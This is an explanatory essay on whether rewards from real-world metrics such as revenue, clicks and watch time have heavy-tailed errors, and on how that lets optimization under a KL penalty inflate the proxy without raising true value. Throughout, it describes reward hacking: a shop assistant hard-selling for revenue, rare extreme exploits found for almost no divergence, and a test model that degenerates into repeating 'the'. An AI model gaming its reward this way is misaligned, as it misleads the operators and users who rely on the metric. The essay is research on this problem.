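# Would rewards based on real-world metrics have heavy-tailed errors?

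## Rewards taken from real-world outcomes, and what a heavy tail is

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system takes an action, a number called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward can come from almost any source. An online shop could train a chat assistant that advises customers, using the money each customer spends after the conversation as the reward. Most conversations would bring in nothing or a few dozen dollars, and a very few would bring in thousands. The shop wants customers who bought something worth keeping, but revenue only approximates that. Whether training on revenue gives the shop what it wants depends a good deal on the rare conversations in which revenue differs greatly from real value. It matters both how often these happen and how large the difference can be.

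The assistant's policy is the rule by which it chooses its replies, and the base policy is the version from which this training starts. The true utility, V, is the value that the designers want from an action, and the proxy, U, is the metric that training optimizes. The proxy error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. If the assistant sells a $900 laptop to a student who needed one, U and V are both 900 and the error is zero. If it talks someone into a $6,000 workstation for writing email, the shop may count the sale as worth nothing once the complaint arrives. Then U is 6,000, V is 0 and all of the reward is error. This split is always possible because X is defined as whatever is left over. But X need not behave like random noise around V, since a hard sell may well raise X while lowering V.

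Designers often limit how far training can move the policy from the base policy, usually measuring the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the trained policy's probability of an action divided by the base policy's, averaged over the actions the trained policy takes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Training then maximizes the average of U minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant's pushiest sales pitch goes from one conversation in a thousand to one in a hundred, while all its other replies keep their relative frequencies. The divergence is then only about 0.014 nats, but the gain in average U depends on how much revenue the pitch brings in.

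### Raters, checkers and outcomes

The best-known form of reinforcement learning for language models uses human raters. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how people compare or grade a model's answers, a second model learns to reproduce their evaluations, and this reward model then scores the language model during further training. Rewards can also come from automatic checkers, such as a program that runs the model's code or a proof system that verifies its proof, and these rewards are typically one for a pass and zero for a failure. An outcome-based reward comes from a measured real-world result of the model's action, such as a click, minutes watched or money spent. That result can also depend on people, but it reflects what they did after getting the model's answer rather than how they judged the answer when reading it.

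Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for rewards based on outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement. Raters who never see the consequences of an action cannot reward a strategy they underestimate, so their understanding limits how good the system can become. Silver and Sutton instead propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and measured carbon dioxide for a system working on the climate. Their longer list of candidates includes profit, sales, visits and likes. Some of these metrics have a maximum, as exam marks and heart rate do, but there is no comparable limit on how often people can like a post.

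Silver and Sutton sketch a system in which a neural network selects and combines such signals to suit the user's goal, instead of maximizing one fixed signal forever. The user's satisfaction is used to adjust the network over time. They think people can often correct a misaligned reward step by step this way, much as managers revise a target when they notice staff gaming it, but they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. The remedy is reasonable for errors common enough to annoy people. It looks weaker if most of the error comes from one conversation in ten thousand, because an average satisfaction score would hardly change.

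Companies already train models on real-world outcomes. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that writes ads and was trained with a reward based on how past ads performed. In a ten-week A/B test, a randomized comparison on live users, it raised click-through rates by 6.7% over a model that only imitated curated ads. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system closer to the shop's assistant, which ranks sales leads for human salespeople and learns from how they perform. Over 160 days, it improved results by 4.7% in one provincial market and 8.7% in another.

 

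Each click or closed sale counts once, however good or bad it was. Revenue has no such limit, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) were worried about rewards of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed error because so many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent. Profit is the right reward for it, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. But a heavy-tailed proxy doesn't necessarily have heavy-tailed error, because its extreme values may come from V, as real profits do.

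### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, described by the survival function P(X > x), the probability that X exceeds x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every t > 0. Otherwise, it is light-tailed.

Most of what follows uses four standard distributions. The tail of the normal distribution (the bell curve) falls faster than an exponential. In the exponential distribution, each additional dollar cuts the probability by the same factor, which makes it just barely light-tailed. A lognormal quantity has a normally distributed logarithm and tends to arise when many positive factors multiply. In a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, each doubling of x cuts the probability by the same factor. In the table, all four have a mean of 100 and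 a standard deviation of 100.

| Distribution | Tail | Above 500 | Above 1,000 | Above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸ | practically never |
| Exponential | light | 1 in 150 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Lognormal | heavy | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 740 million |
| Pareto | heavy | 1 in 180 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 250,000 |

At 500, the Pareto value is rarer than the exponential one. It becomes the more common of the two only further into the tail, where there are few observations.

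In a power law, P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α), where the tail index α measures how heavy the tail is. Doubling x halves this probability when α is 1 and quarters it when α is 2, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. The index also determines which averages exist, because the mean of X^k is finite only when k is below α. The Pareto distribution in the table has an index of about 2.4, so it has a finite mean and variance but no finite third moment. The variance is infinite when the index is between 1 and 2, and the mean is infinite too when the index is 1 or below. A sample estimate of an infinite variance or mean never settles, because occasional huge observations keep raising it. The lognormal is also heavy-tailed, although all its moments are finite. Some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal.

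### Metrics with a ceiling

No real metric is strictly heavy-tailed, because every real metric has an upper limit. A person can watch at most 24 hours of video in a day, for example, and a shop can sell only the stock it has. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

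The effect of a ceiling depends partly on the amount of data. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) shows this for power laws with an index below 2. It calls truncation soft if the expected number of observations that would have passed the ceiling shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and hard if that number grows without limit. Sums of observations behave as if there were no ceiling under soft truncation, but under hard truncation they approach a normal distribution and much of the heavy-tailed behaviour disappears. Suppose sales start at $10, follow a power law with index 1.5 and cannot exceed $100,000. Without the limit, one sale in a million would be larger than that. A shop with ten thousand sales will almost certainly have none affected by the limit, while a platform with a hundred million will have about a hundred.

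These results concern sums of random draws, but a policy in training shifts probability towards whatever earned a high reward, so the height of the limit matters too. In this example, one sale at the limit is worth more than three thousand average ones.

### Reading a tail from data

The usual first step is to plot the share of observations above each size x against x, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power law gives a straight line whose slope is −α, while an exponential bends sharply downwards. Many other distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight over the range they plotted. Fitting a line to a histogram is even less reliable, and on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5 it gave estimates between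 1.2 and 1.5.

The Hill estimator is a better way to estimate α. It takes the observations above a chosen threshold, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the threshold, and divides one by that average. For sales of $1,200, $1,500, $2,500 and $6,000 over a threshold of $1,000, the logarithms average 0.82, so the estimate of α is about 1.2. Four sales are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 or so. The estimate also depends on the threshold, so analysts often plot it for many thresholds (a Hill plot) and look for a range where it stays level. The estimator gives a value for α even when the data don't follow a power law.

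Papers report tail heaviness under different conventions, so their figures can't always be compared directly. Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative frequency of each value. This exponent is one larger than the index of the survival function. For visits to websites they fitted an exponent of 1.81, so the survival index is 0.81 and the fitted law has no finite mean. A reader who mistook 1.81 for the survival index would conclude that the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues went on to reject a pure power law for these data. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, plot Hill's estimate as 1/α, so a higher value in their graph means a heavier tail.

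Telling a power law from a lognormal is harder. Malevergne and colleagues explain why by writing the lognormal as a power law whose index rises slowly with x. Over a thousandfold range, the index rises by ln(1000)/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If σ is 3.4, it rises by only 0.3, and the log-log plot looks straight. If σ is 1.25, it rises by about 1.5 over just a hundredfold range, and a good test can detect the bend. Knowing that the quantity grows by random percentages does not settle the question either, because such growth produces a lognormal on its own but a power law if a small added term keeps the smallest values from shrinking to zero.

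So the evidence is often ambiguous. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for just one of the 24 data sets they examined. *Sales Distribution of Consumer Electronics* (2010) could not reject a power law for the top of one day's sales, but it had only 68 points there. Both distributions are heavy-tailed, so the choice between them hardly matters for some questions, but it greatly affects extrapolation. In the table above, a value over 10,000 is about three thousand times as likely under the Pareto distribution as under the lognormal.

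A power law that fits a small sample can fail in a larger one. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) analysed 2.1 billion movements by 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile. The distances looked like a power law in samples of a thousand to a hundred thousand, but not in samples of several million. Much of the resemblance came from pooling different users. In samples of equal size, tests rejected the power law for 53% of individual users but for only 17% of samples that mixed users together. A shop's sales log similarly mixes students, families and company buyers, so a power law in the whole log is weak evidence about how much more the assistant could get any one customer to spend.

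## Why the tail of the error decides what optimization achieves

Designers penalize KL divergence to keep the trained policy close to behaviour for which the metric is a fair guide to value. How well this works depends on how much extra reward a policy can gain per nat. In symbols, the divergence of a trained policy π from a base policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. If an action becomes a million times as likely and the new policy always takes it, its term is 13.8. If it becomes a million times as likely but still happens only once in 10,000 times, its term is about 0.0014. A huge relative change is therefore cheap as long as the action stays rare. An extreme enough reward can make even a rare action worthwhile, and Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy-tailed reward the possible gain has no limit.

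### Large gains for almost no divergence

The proof starts from the distribution of the reward U under the base policy, shifted so that its mean is zero. For a target gain c and a threshold t larger than c, it constructs a new distribution that gives outcomes above t a total probability of c/t. Outcomes above t keep their frequencies relative to each other, and so do outcomes below t.

The mean rises by about c or more. The outcomes above t together add more than (c/t) · t = c to the mean, because each is greater than t. The outcomes below t have a mean slightly under zero, which approaches zero as t grows.

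The divergence has only two terms, because all outcomes on the same side of t change by the same factor:

KL = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t) / P(U ≤ t)] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

As t grows, 1 − c/t and P(U ≤ t) both approach one, so the first term vanishes. The second term is less than (c/t) · ln[1 / P(U > t)], since c/t is below one. By the definition of a heavy tail, P(U > t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. Then ln[1 / P(U > t)] < at, so the second term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the second term would approach a positive value.

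Suppose the reward follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 and a minimum of 1, so that its mean is 1.5. One outcome in a billion exceeds 1,000, and those that do average 1,500. A policy that raises their share to 1% has a mean of 0.01 × 1,500 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 16.5. Its divergence is 0.01 · ln(10⁷) + 0.99 · ln(0.99), or about 0.15 nats. Rarer outcomes give the same gain for less:

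| Outcomes made more likely | Base probability | New probability | New mean | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |
| above 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 16.5 | 0.0000004 |

Raising the penalty does not solve the problem. With β = 100, the penalty on the first policy cancels its gain of 15, but the penalty on the second is only about 0.03. For every β, some threshold makes the penalty negligible, so the penalized reward has no maximum. A ceiling on the reward helps. With a ceiling of 100, the same gain would require more than ten times the divergence in the first row.

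The argument so far is about distributions of rewards, but a policy chooses actions. Kwa and colleagues extend it to settings like language models, in which the chosen tokens fully determine the text and the average reward depends only on the finished text. They reweight whole texts by their reward, then work out the token probabilities that would produce the new distribution. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so this adds no divergence beyond that between the reward distributions. However, the average rewards must be heavy-tailed across different texts, not just the chance outcomes that follow any one text.

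### What a light tail guarantees

If a quantity is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits its mean, and the mean returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. Exponential tilting gives the highest mean for a given divergence. It multiplies the probability of each outcome x by e^(x/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the language model that maximizes reward within a KL limit. The tilted mean is finite under a light tail when λ is large enough, but infinite under a heavy tail for every λ.

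The main result follows from applying this to the true utility V. Suppose V is light-tailed but error makes U heavy-tailed. Then some policies have an average U as high as one likes with almost no divergence from the base policy, so their average V is no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. However, V can still fall. If V has a heavy lower tail, the same proof applied to −V shows that the average V can fall a long way with almost no divergence. For the shop's assistant, this could happen if one conversation in 100,000 led to a ruinous lawsuit.

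The limits for light-tailed rewards are much tighter. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when the reward's tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence. For a normal reward with standard deviation σ, the largest gain is σ√(2 · KL), so 0.15 nats allows a gain of at most 0.55 standard deviations. A normal reward with the same standard deviation as the Pareto example would need 150 nats for a gain of 15, about a thousand times the divergence in the first row of the table.

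A click is worth either zero or one, which limits how much optimization can raise the metric. If 2% of the base policy's recommendations get a click, 0.15 nats can raise the rate to at most about 13.5%. That is still nearly a sevenfold increase, and all of it could come from misleading headlines, so a light tail alone does not ensure that V rises.

For that, Kwa and colleagues also assume that error and true utility are independent under the base policy. If both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V under the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. This follows from the tilting formula, in which the optimal policy multiplies each probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(X/β) · e^(V/β). Under independence, the error's factor averages to the same constant at every level of V, so V has the same distribution as if the designers had trained on V itself with the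 same β. The error's only effect is to increase the divergence. Strictly, the result needs tails lighter than every exponential, as the normal distribution's are. With exactly exponential tails, the average of e^(U/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

### Keeping only the highest scores

The tail plays the same role without a KL penalty. In a simpler model of optimization, we keep only the outcomes whose U exceeds a threshold t and calculate their average V. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, is similar.

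Kwa and colleagues proved two results for this model when X and V are independent. If the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the average V among the selected outcomes returns to its base value as t rises. If the tail of X falls faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without bound. Under a heavy tail, a little extra V barely improves an outcome's chance of passing a high threshold, so selection barely distinguishes good outcomes from average ones. With the Pareto error from the example and a threshold of 100, an outcome with V = 1 is only 1.03 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 5, it is about 110 times as likely.

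They also simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 candidates, giving V twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, V kept rising. With heavy-tailed error (lognormal or Student-t), V rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to fall somewhere between a hundred and a thousand candidates. So the decline may appear only under strong selection, and a test with ten candidates would not have shown it.

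El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same model through the correlation between U and V among the outcomes with the highest U. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation fades to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and of a strong one when it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm. Their main cases with independent error are these:

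| True utility V | Error X | Correlation among the top scores | Average V as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | falls towards zero, very slowly | keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | exactly zero beyond some point | levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | turns negative, then returns to zero | rises, then falls back to its starting level |

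Independent error can produce a negative correlation between U and V among the outcomes that pass a threshold, because a power-law variable tends to overshoot a threshold by an amount proportional to the threshold. With a tail index of 3, errors above x average 1.5x. Suppose U must exceed 100. An outcome with V = 0 needs an error above 100, and those errors average 150, so U averages 150. An outcome with V = 20 needs an error above only 80, and those errors average 120, so U averages 140, which is lower even though the outcome is better.

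El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this: if U and V have correlation ρ across all outcomes, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outcomes can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting only about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Few real metrics come anywhere near the correlation of 0.99995 needed to select the top 1% safely.

The rule is a warning for heavy-tailed error and doesn't hold in general. For normal error, they estimate that the correlation among the top scores stays clearly positive until the selected fraction falls to about e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of V. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about one in fifty billion. The rule can also be too strict when the error follows a power law. In one of their examples, V has a power-law tail as well, and the harm begins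 only when about one outcome in four million is selected, while the rule would have limited selection to one in 256. A high correlation over ordinary outcomes can therefore lead to very different results under strong optimization, depending on the tails of the distribution, which hardly affect the correlation.

### When the error depends on true utility

Independence is the least plausible assumption here, as the shop's hard sell illustrates. The reassuring results for light-tailed error depend on it, but the proof that bad policies exist does not.

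*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true and a spurious part and finds that training by exponential tilting adds an extra factor, which depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. Suppose the error is normal with mean zero at every level of true quality V, but its variance s² differs between levels. The extra factor is then e^(s²/(2β²)), which grows much faster as β shrinks than V's own factor, e^(V/β). Strong optimization therefore favours outcomes with the least reliable scores, whatever their value.

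Kwa and colleagues give an example for selection above a threshold. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The metric is unbiased at every level of V and exact for the best outcomes, yet nearly all the very high scores come from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average V of the selected outcomes approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because outcomes near the top of the range from −1 to 1 are the most likely in that range to pass a high threshold, but it still stops rising. With independent error of variance 4, the average would have risen without limit, so making the metric more accurate for the best outcomes made the result worse.

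The same thing can happen when answers are either right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that scores right answers higher on average but gives wrong answers more varied scores, where both sets of scores are normally distributed. As the number of candidates n grows, the top score comes increasingly often from a wrong answer, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. They estimate that the highest-scoring right and wrong answers score equally when n is about exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)]. If right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 candidates.

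Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two kinds of dependence in full. In the first, V and X are jointly normal, so they can be correlated but the spread of the error is the same at every level of V. The average V among outcomes with U above a high threshold m is then about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of V, b that of X, and c their covariance. When a is larger than b this always rises with m, although the correlation between U and V among the top scores still fades to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. If c is below −a, V falls as U rises, but then the metric was negatively correlated with V before anyone optimized it. A designer could notice that in ordinary data, which is not true of the unequal variances in the previous two examples.

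In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and largest where V is smallest. V starts with a mean of 1 and cannot go below zero, and optimization drives it towards zero. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which V only returns to its starting level. V also falls faster when the tail is lighter. At a threshold of 10, the average V is about 0.01 if the tail index is 2 and about 0.001 if it is 3. In this construction, an error of a given size is rarer under the lighter tail, so it occurs only at a smaller V. We therefore cannot rank two metrics by danger from their tail indices unless we also know how the error relates to value.

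El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the average V falls without limit even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V. Only its tail changes, getting heavier as V falls. They also simulated a recommender whose users come to want what they have already seen. The metric underestimated this effect, but its correlation with true satisfaction was still 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the metric had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The simulation is far too simple to predict what a real platform would do, but it shows how feedback between users and a recommender can create a large error that an ordinary correlation does not reveal.

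### Overoptimization of reward models

Dependence may also explain a well-known experimental result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized language models against these proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. They fitted the gold reward with d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for 60,000.

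A KL penalty made little difference to this pattern. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

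Independent normal error can't explain the fall, because it would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy misjudging unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this account. When a proxy is wrong only about the best answers, performance looks acceptable at a small divergence and then collapses as the divergence grows.

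Kwa and colleagues came to a similar explanation from the theory. Since the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, they attribute the fall in gold reward to dependence, suggesting that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavy-tailed error while the open models did not. Either cause could make the gold reward rise and then fall, so the published curves cannot show which is right. In both cases, a light-tailed metric alone would not have guaranteed safety.

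### Whether training finds the bad policies

The theorem for heavy-tailed rewards proves that bad policies exist, but training might never reach them. In the Pareto example, the base policy would produce a reward above 1,000 about once in a billion attempts and one above a million about once in 10¹⁸. A system that learns by trial and error would probably never see a reward above a million unless it worked up to it through less extreme outcomes or knew enough about the reward to produce an extreme one deliberately. Rewards that large would also stand out in the training records. But the trained policy could be hard to recognize as bad. If it behaves like the base policy in all but one of 100,000 conversations, a review of a few thousand would most likely find nothing.

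Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy and the divergence will both grow during training, so V can still rise. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to keep the divergence near a fixed target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the metric, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the reward, better ordinary answers add almost nothing to it. Giving up that quality leaves more of the fixed divergence for exploits, so training tends to sacrifice it.

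They tried this on a small language model, using a reward model's score as V and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. With a divergence target of 0.5, the model wrote reasonable text midway through training, though it used "the" rather often. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They had not clipped the rewards, though clipping would have prevented this.

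Zhang and colleagues ran a less artificial test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They raised the scores of an ordinary reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, rose and then collapsed. The transformation also changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty, so the tail was not the only difference between the runs, but adding heavy-tailed noise instead gave a similar pattern. Penalties that rise more steeply than the KL penalty for large increases in probability, such as the chi-squared penalty, can avoid the problem in theory.

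Formal guarantees for training do not yet cover the heavy-tailed case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves limits on the losses of KL-penalized learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Whether this threatens ordinary training from human feedback depends on the tails of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal and the larger model's were ambiguous. They then used the larger model to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model, which is a more realistic base policy. These scores looked roughly normal, and a Hill plot showed no sign of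 a power law.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The sequences it found had only modest scores, and the chat model would almost never have written them. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. In the Pareto example, 1% of outcomes raised the mean elevenfold with a divergence of only 0.15 nats.

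This is good evidence against an obvious heavy tail, but it doesn't rule one out. A sample of 16,000 from the Pareto distribution with index 3 would typically have a maximum of about 25, far below the 1,000 at which the exploits in the example begin. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a better search might find much higher scores. Zhang and colleagues also describe commonly used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they found heavier tails when they trained a policy to search for a reward model's weaknesses. The tail may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats it as a property of each prompt, and a pooled sample would obscure differences between prompts.

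The measurements also concern U, not the error. A light-tailed U usually means a light-tailed X, but two heavy tails could in principle cancel if large errors always came with equally large losses in V. A high-scoring answer that does great harm would be such a case, and it could not be detected from the distribution of scores. Most importantly, both groups measured trained models' scores on text, not rewards based on what people did afterwards, such as how long they watched or how much they spent.

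## How clicks, watch time, sales and shares are distributed

The distribution of a reward based on people's behavior depends on what each number counts. In a video app's log, watch time has one distribution across single views, another across users' monthly totals, and a third across videos' totals. Totals can be very unequal even if single views are not, because a few users watch all day and a few videos reach millions of people. A training reward usually scores one action, such as a recommendation or a conversation, but most published figures are totals per user or per item, because companies need those to judge their A/B tests.

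All these figures describe U, the metric itself. None of the data sets records what a click or a purchase was really worth, so they don't show the distribution of the error X.

### Clicks

If a recommendation earns a reward of 1 when it is clicked and 0 otherwise, then at a click rate of 2% the largest possible reward is 50 times the average.

An item's total clicks, unlike its click rate, can have a heavy tail, but only if the number of times the app showed it has one. This is because the total is the number of showings multiplied by the click rate, which cannot exceed one. The same applies to users, because someone who sees a hundred times as many recommendations as others can click a hundred times as often. In *Beyond Normality*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) list click-through rate among the online metrics that depart from a normal distribution. They attribute this mainly to a large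 majority of barely active users and a small minority with extremely high values.

Such departures do not prove that a tail is heavy, because a rare but bounded event can have similar skewness and kurtosis. Gong and colleagues use these two measures, which average the third and fourth powers of the distance from the mean, in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. For the time that users spend hosting live streams, which most users never do, they found 5.1 and 41.9. The lognormal with a mean and standard deviation of 100, which is heavy-tailed, has similar values of 4 and 41. But a click with a probability of 2%, which can never exceed one, has values of 6.9 and 48.

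The number of videos each user uploads is even more unequal. Between 5% and 10% of users upload 60% to 70% of the videos, and the skewness is 14.9. Gong and colleagues calculate that a standard significance test on the number of fans a streamer has may need hundreds of millions of users to be reliable. That sample size corresponds to a skewness of several hundred by their formula.

### Time spent on pages, music and video

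Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, studied how long people stay on web pages. They used two weeks of records from a browser plug-in and kept the 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 visits each. To each page they fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of staying longer than t is

P(T > t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

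The scale λ is the time by which 63% of visitors have left, and the shape k determines the tail. When k is 1, the distribution is exponential. When k is below 1, the tail is heavy but lighter than any power law's, and all the distribution's moments are finite. When k is above 1, the tail is lighter than an exponential's.

The fitted shape was below 1 on 98.5% of the pages, which means that the longer visitors have stayed, the less likely they are to leave in the next second. Liu and colleagues think people first skim a page to see whether it is useful, and read on only if it is. The few pages with a shape above 1 were more often about entertainment, travel or vehicles. The scale was at most 70 seconds on 80% of the pages. The Weibull distribution described held-out visits better than an exponential distribution did on more than 85% of the pages.

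If visit lengths follow a Weibull distribution with a scale of 70 seconds and, for illustration, a shape of 0.7, about one visit in 90 lasts more than ten minutes and one in 16,000 lasts more than half an hour. Under an exponential distribution with the same scale, the figures would be one in 5,300 and one in 150 billion. The data provide little evidence about visits much longer than half an hour. Sessions ended after half an hour of inactivity, and Liu and colleagues dropped the last page of every session because they could not tell when the visitor had left it.

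The evidence from music streaming is more mixed. In *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming*, Vasiloudis, Vahabi and colleagues (2017) examined four million sessions on a major streaming service, where a break of 30 minutes or more ended a session. They fitted a Weibull distribution to each user's session lengths. The shape parameter was 1 or less for 44% of users and above 1 for the rest, whose very long sessions were rarer than an exponential distribution would predict. They caution that chance may account for some of the variation between users.

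*Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed views of short videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. Many views ended almost at once, when people swiped the video away. The distribution of the other watch times depended on the video. A cooking video had one peak for people who left early and another for those who finished it. A beauty video had a third peak for people who played it again, and a compilation of film scenes had peaks at the scene changes, where people tended to leave.

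Zhao and colleagues model each user's watch time on each video as a mixture of one exponential distribution, for quick skips, and several normal distributions. Any such mixture has a light tail. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), which builds on this model, attributes the longest watch times to people who finish a video or replay it. Replays can make the watch time longer than the video, but a viewer would have to play a 30-second video 120 times to spend an hour on it.

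The pooled log can have a heavy tail even if watch time has a light tail for every user and video. If each watch time is exponential, but its rate varies between users and videos according to a gamma distribution with shape 3, the pooled watch times follow a power law with index 3. Mixing produced an apparent power law among the phone users in Chile in a similar way. But a power law in watch time would require some combinations of user and video to have enormous average watch times, which the length of the day rules out.

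Each user's daily watch time also can't exceed 24 hours. If the average user watches for an hour a day, nobody can watch more than 24 times the average. That allows a lot of inequality, but not the values hundreds or thousands of times the mean that made exploits so easy in the Pareto example.

### Spending and sales

Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, analyzed a sample of ten million from two weeks of eBay's records. Only a small portion of customers bought anything, and 89% of those buyers spent less than $200. The top 1% of buyers each spent between $1,250 and a couple of hundred thousand dollars, and together accounted for 28% of all spending. Wang and Burke warn that these figures are not representative of eBay's sales.

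Wang and Burke tried several standard distributions, including the exponential and the lognormal, before settling on a three-part model. Customers who bought nothing count as zero, spending up to a cutoff follows a truncated exponential, and spending beyond it follows a Pareto distribution. The Hill estimator gave an index between 1 and 2 for the Pareto part, which therefore has infinite variance. If the index is 1.5, buyers who spend more than $1,250 spend $3,750 on average, and those who spend more than $12,500 average $37,500. Wang and Burke wanted a simple model that was good enough for their purpose, so their fit does not rule out a lognormal tail.

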